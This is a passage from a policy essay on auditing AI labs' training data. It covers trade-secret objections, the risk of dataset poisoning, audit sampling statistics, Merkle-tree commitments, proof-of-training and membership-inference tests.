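xAI's trade-secret argument is strongest for the mix of sources and the methods of filtering them, which took money and experiments to develop. The EU form doesn't require either. The argument is weaker for a list of crawled domains, since website owners can already see a lab's crawler in their server logs. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* raises a different objection: xAI is claiming secrecy for personal data and copyrighted works that it got from other people. The advocacy group has a point about fairness, though a collection can be a trade secret even if its contents aren't.

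Security is a better reason for keeping exact lists private. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that for $60 they could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in two large public datasets, because the datasets consisted of lists of web addresses. A lab that publishes every address it crawls could help an attacker plant harmful pages before the next crawl. This risk doesn't justify hiding the names of large websites or speech corpora, which an attacker could guess.

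Labs also risk being sued, and their lawyers would reasonably prefer plaintiffs who, like the Chicago narrators, have no list to search. But the EU introduced the summaries partly to help people enforce their rights, so the risk of a lawsuit can't be a good reason to keep the summaries vague.

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that well-funded labs should be able to produce a summary of their training data if smaller developers can. The comparison isn't quite fair, because some of those smaller developers train mainly on open data and have less to hide, but it does show that cost and workload are poor excuses for the largest companies.

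Speakers couldn't learn from even a perfect summary whether a lab had used their recordings. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) compares these rules with nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to which disclosures work. People who want to know about their own data can try a privacy request, and Anthropic's instructions for these requests cover material from public websites. Someone has to inspect a lab's records to find out whether they are right.

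### An audit in five steps

An auditor could check a lab's training data in this order:

1. **List the sources.** The lab provides every source, the number of items from it and the permission it relies on. The auditor compares the list with invoices, crawler logs and storage records to find anything missing.
2. **Draw a sample from each source.** The auditor chooses the items at random, after the lab has fixed the list.
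3. **Trace each item back to a permission.** For a recording, this means finding the speaker's code and the form that the speaker signed. For a web page, it means finding the terms and robots.txt file from the day of the crawl.
4. **Trace withdrawals forward.** The auditor picks past withdrawals and searches for the material in every later training set, including transcripts and other derived data.
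5. **Check that this was the data used.** The auditor compares the examined files with the training run's own logs.

An auditor can trace recordings back to a permission to find those that never had one, but must also trace withdrawals forward to find recordings whose permission was valid until the speaker withdrew it. Financial auditors work in both directions for the same reason.

A sample from the lab's list of withdrawals can't reveal requests the lab failed to record. The auditor could test for those by opening ordinary accounts, contributing distinctive chats, withdrawing them and checking whether they appear in the next training set. Given the Alexa case, the auditor should search every database, not only the one that held the original chats.

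The auditor also has to decide in advance what counts as a failure. An item with no record of permission should count as one, because otherwise a lab could improve its result by losing its records.

Much of the last step is simple arithmetic. Suppose a lab says it trained once on 10 trillion tokens, in batches of 20 million. The run should have taken 500,000 batches. If the logs show 550,000, the lab has to explain another trillion tokens, which could be repeated data or a source missing from the list.

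### How many items to check

If a proportion p of items lack permission, the chance that a random sample of n items contains none of them is (1 − p)^n. With a sample of 300 and a proportion of 1%, that chance is 4.9%. An auditor who checks 300 random items and finds none that lack permission can therefore say with 95% confidence that the proportion is below about 1%. When a sample contains no such items, dividing 3 by the sample size gives this upper limit quickly.

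A rate below 1% can still mean a lot of data. In a training set of 10 billion documents, 0.1% is 10 million. An auditor who sampled 300 documents would miss all of them 74% of the time, because 0.999^300 is 0.74. The auditor would need to sample about 3,000 documents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Sampling each source separately is much more efficient when the problem is concentrated in one place. Suppose the 10 billion documents come from these four sources:

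| Source | Documents | Expected number in one sample of 300 | Chance that the sample has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 9.5 billion | 285 | Almost nil |
| Licensed articles | 400 million | 12 | Under 0.001% |
| User chats | 90 million | 2.7 | 7% |
| Podcast transcripts | 10 million | 0.3 | 74% |

If no podcaster gave permission, a single sample from the whole dataset would probably miss the problem, but the first transcript in a separate sample of podcasts would reveal it. Sampling 300 documents from each of the four sources means checking 1,200. At 15 minutes each, that takes 300 hours, or about eight weeks for one person.

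A few refinements matter in practice:

- Each of the four results has its own 5% chance of being too optimistic. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the auditor should check about 440 items per source.
- One failure doesn't make the sample useless. With three failures in 300, the auditor can still say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 2.6%.
- Clips from the same speaker usually share a consent form. To check consent in a speech corpus, the auditor should sample speakers, since someone with only ten clips would hardly ever turn up in a sample of clips.
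- Labs often train on their best data several times. An auditor who cares about influence on the model should give repeated items a greater chance of selection.

### Fixing the dataset in advance

A dishonest lab could tidy its dataset before the auditor arrives. A cryptographic commitment prevents this by fixing the contents without revealing them. The usual method is a Merkle tree:

1. The lab computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each document together with a random number. The random number stops outsiders from checking guesses about the contents.
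2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until only one hash is left.
3. It publishes the last hash, or gives it to the auditor, before training starts.
4. The auditor later picks a document by number. The lab produces it with the hashes needed to recompute the path to the published one.

If the lab has changed the document, the result won't match. For 10 billion documents, each path needs 34 hashes, or about one kilobyte. Hashing the text, about 40 terabytes, would take around 11 hours at one gigabyte a second, which is far less computation than training requires.

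The commitment doesn't show that the lab had permission to use the listed data, that the list was complete, or that the lab trained on it. A lab could commit to a clean dataset and train on a different one.

### Linking a model to its data

In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way to close that gap. The lab saves versions of the model during training and records the order of the data. An auditor then reruns parts of the training from one saved version to the next and checks that the results agree. Models also do better temporarily on data they have just seen, so the auditor can test a saved version on the documents listed just before it in the record. If it shows no such improvement, the record doesn't match the saved version.

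Rerunning even 1% of the training run for the largest Llama 3.1 model would cost about $617,000, at the $2 per processor hour assumed earlier. If the lab had slipped unlisted recordings into one short stretch of the run, rerunning a random 1% would miss them about 99% of the time. Auditors also have to allow for small differences between runs, because processors don't always do the steps of a calculation in the same order.

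The finished model alone is much weaker evidence. In 2022 Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed, with small image classifiers, that training on two different datasets can produce nearly the same parameters. A lab could therefore produce a plausible training history that omits a withdrawn item, even if it had used that item. This would be much harder if the lab had committed to its dataset before training.

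Zero-knowledge proofs would let a lab prove that a cryptographically committed dataset produced a particular model without showing anyone the data. They aren't practical for frontier models yet. Kaizen, a system published in 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. The largest Llama 3.1 model has about 40,000 times as many parameters.

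### Testing a model for a text or a voice

People without access to the lab's files can only test the model. They can use a membership test to try to infer from the model's behaviour whether a particular item was in its training data. Most of these tests look for signs that the model responds to the item as it does to data it was trained on.

Tests for whether a particular item was in the training data work badly on large language models. Researchers usually report the chance that a test ranks a random training item above a random unused one, so guessing scores 0.5. In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues tried several tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that most barely beat guessing. In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues trained many comparison models, a method that takes far more computation, but still scored below 0.7 in realistic conditions. A large model sees most documents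 only once or a few times, so each has little detectable effect on it.

Some earlier tests for whether a model had been trained on a document only appeared to work, because researchers had taken the unused documents from after the model's training date. The used and unused documents therefore differed in obvious ways, such as the years they mentioned. In 2024 Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr told the two groups apart more accurately with simple methods that didn't use the model.

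Tests for a speaker can use more evidence than tests for a single clip, because they can combine many clips. Yuantian Miao and colleagues reported over 80% accuracy when they tested whether Apple's Siri had trained on particular users' voices. But in the unlearning experiment on 100 VCTK speakers, a simple test reached only 60.1%, even with access to the model's internal activity.

Even 80% accuracy isn't enough to accuse a lab of using a narrator's recordings. Suppose a lab used recordings of 50 out of 1,000 narrators, and all 1,000 use a test that is right 80% of the time, both for those 50 and for the other 950. The test would correctly flag 40 narrators and wrongly flag 190, so the lab would have used recordings of only 17% of those flagged.

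Rights holders can get much stronger evidence if they prepare before publishing. A publisher could write 1,000 random sentences, pick one at random to put on its website, and keep the others secret. A model that wasn't trained on the published sentence would have only a 0.1% chance of assigning it a higher probability than all 999 others. A speech dataset's custodian could do the same with sentences for volunteers to read aloud. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues found in 2024 that long sentences had to be repeated many times in the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model before a test could detect them, with an AUC of 0.75 (0.5 is chance). Software that removes duplicates might delete those repeats before training.

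A negative result doesn't rule out that the lab used the item, because the model may have learned from it without any detectable trace in its output. The best evidence from a model alone is still a long, distinctive passage that it reproduces word for word.

### Who could do the audit

Several bodies could already examine some of the records, though none has the whole job.

| Auditor | Access | Main limit |
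|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Can demand information and evaluate models, with outside experts if needed | Won't check individual works |
| EU data protection authority | Can demand access to personal data and to premises | Covers only personal data |
| Experts in a lawsuit | Whatever a judge orders | Covers only that dispute, usually in confidence |
| Licensor or speech custodian | Whatever its contract allows | Sees only its own data |
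| Audit firm hired by the lab | Could see everything | The lab chooses and pays it |

A data protection authority could come closest to auditing speech data from start to finish, because recognisable voices are personal data. It would need engineers who can search training data, and few regulators have many.

Outsiders can inspect a lab's data without taking a copy, as lawsuits have shown. In its copyright case, The New York Times searched OpenAI's training data on computers that OpenAI controlled. TechCrunch reported in November 2024 that the newspaper and another publisher had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased the search results from one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without its folder structure and file names. An auditor should keep its own notes and results somewhere the lab can't alter them.

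An audit firm working in the same way could publish the failure rate for each type of source but keep the items secret. This would answer most of the labs' concerns about trade secrets and security. For the result to be credible, the lab shouldn't be able to veto the sample or block publication of a bad result.

### What the lab needs beforehand

No auditor can trace an item if the lab has lost its connection to the source. Before an audit can work, the lab would need several things that careful speech custodians already keep:

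- an item code that survives cutting and shuffling, with a speaker code for recordings;
- the evidence for each permission, as in CANDOR's register, but linked to individual speakers where their answers differ;
- old versions of consent forms, licences and website terms;
- a dated log of withdrawals, including the codes of the items removed;
- links from transcripts and synthetic speech back to the original recordings.

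It would also need a saved list of the items used in each training run, which matters less to a custodian that only distributes recordings.

A lab can find out in an afternoon how ready it is for an audit. Staff could pick 20 random passages from the data used in the last training run and try to find the source and permission for each. If they can't do this with full access to their own systems, an outside auditor won't be able to either.
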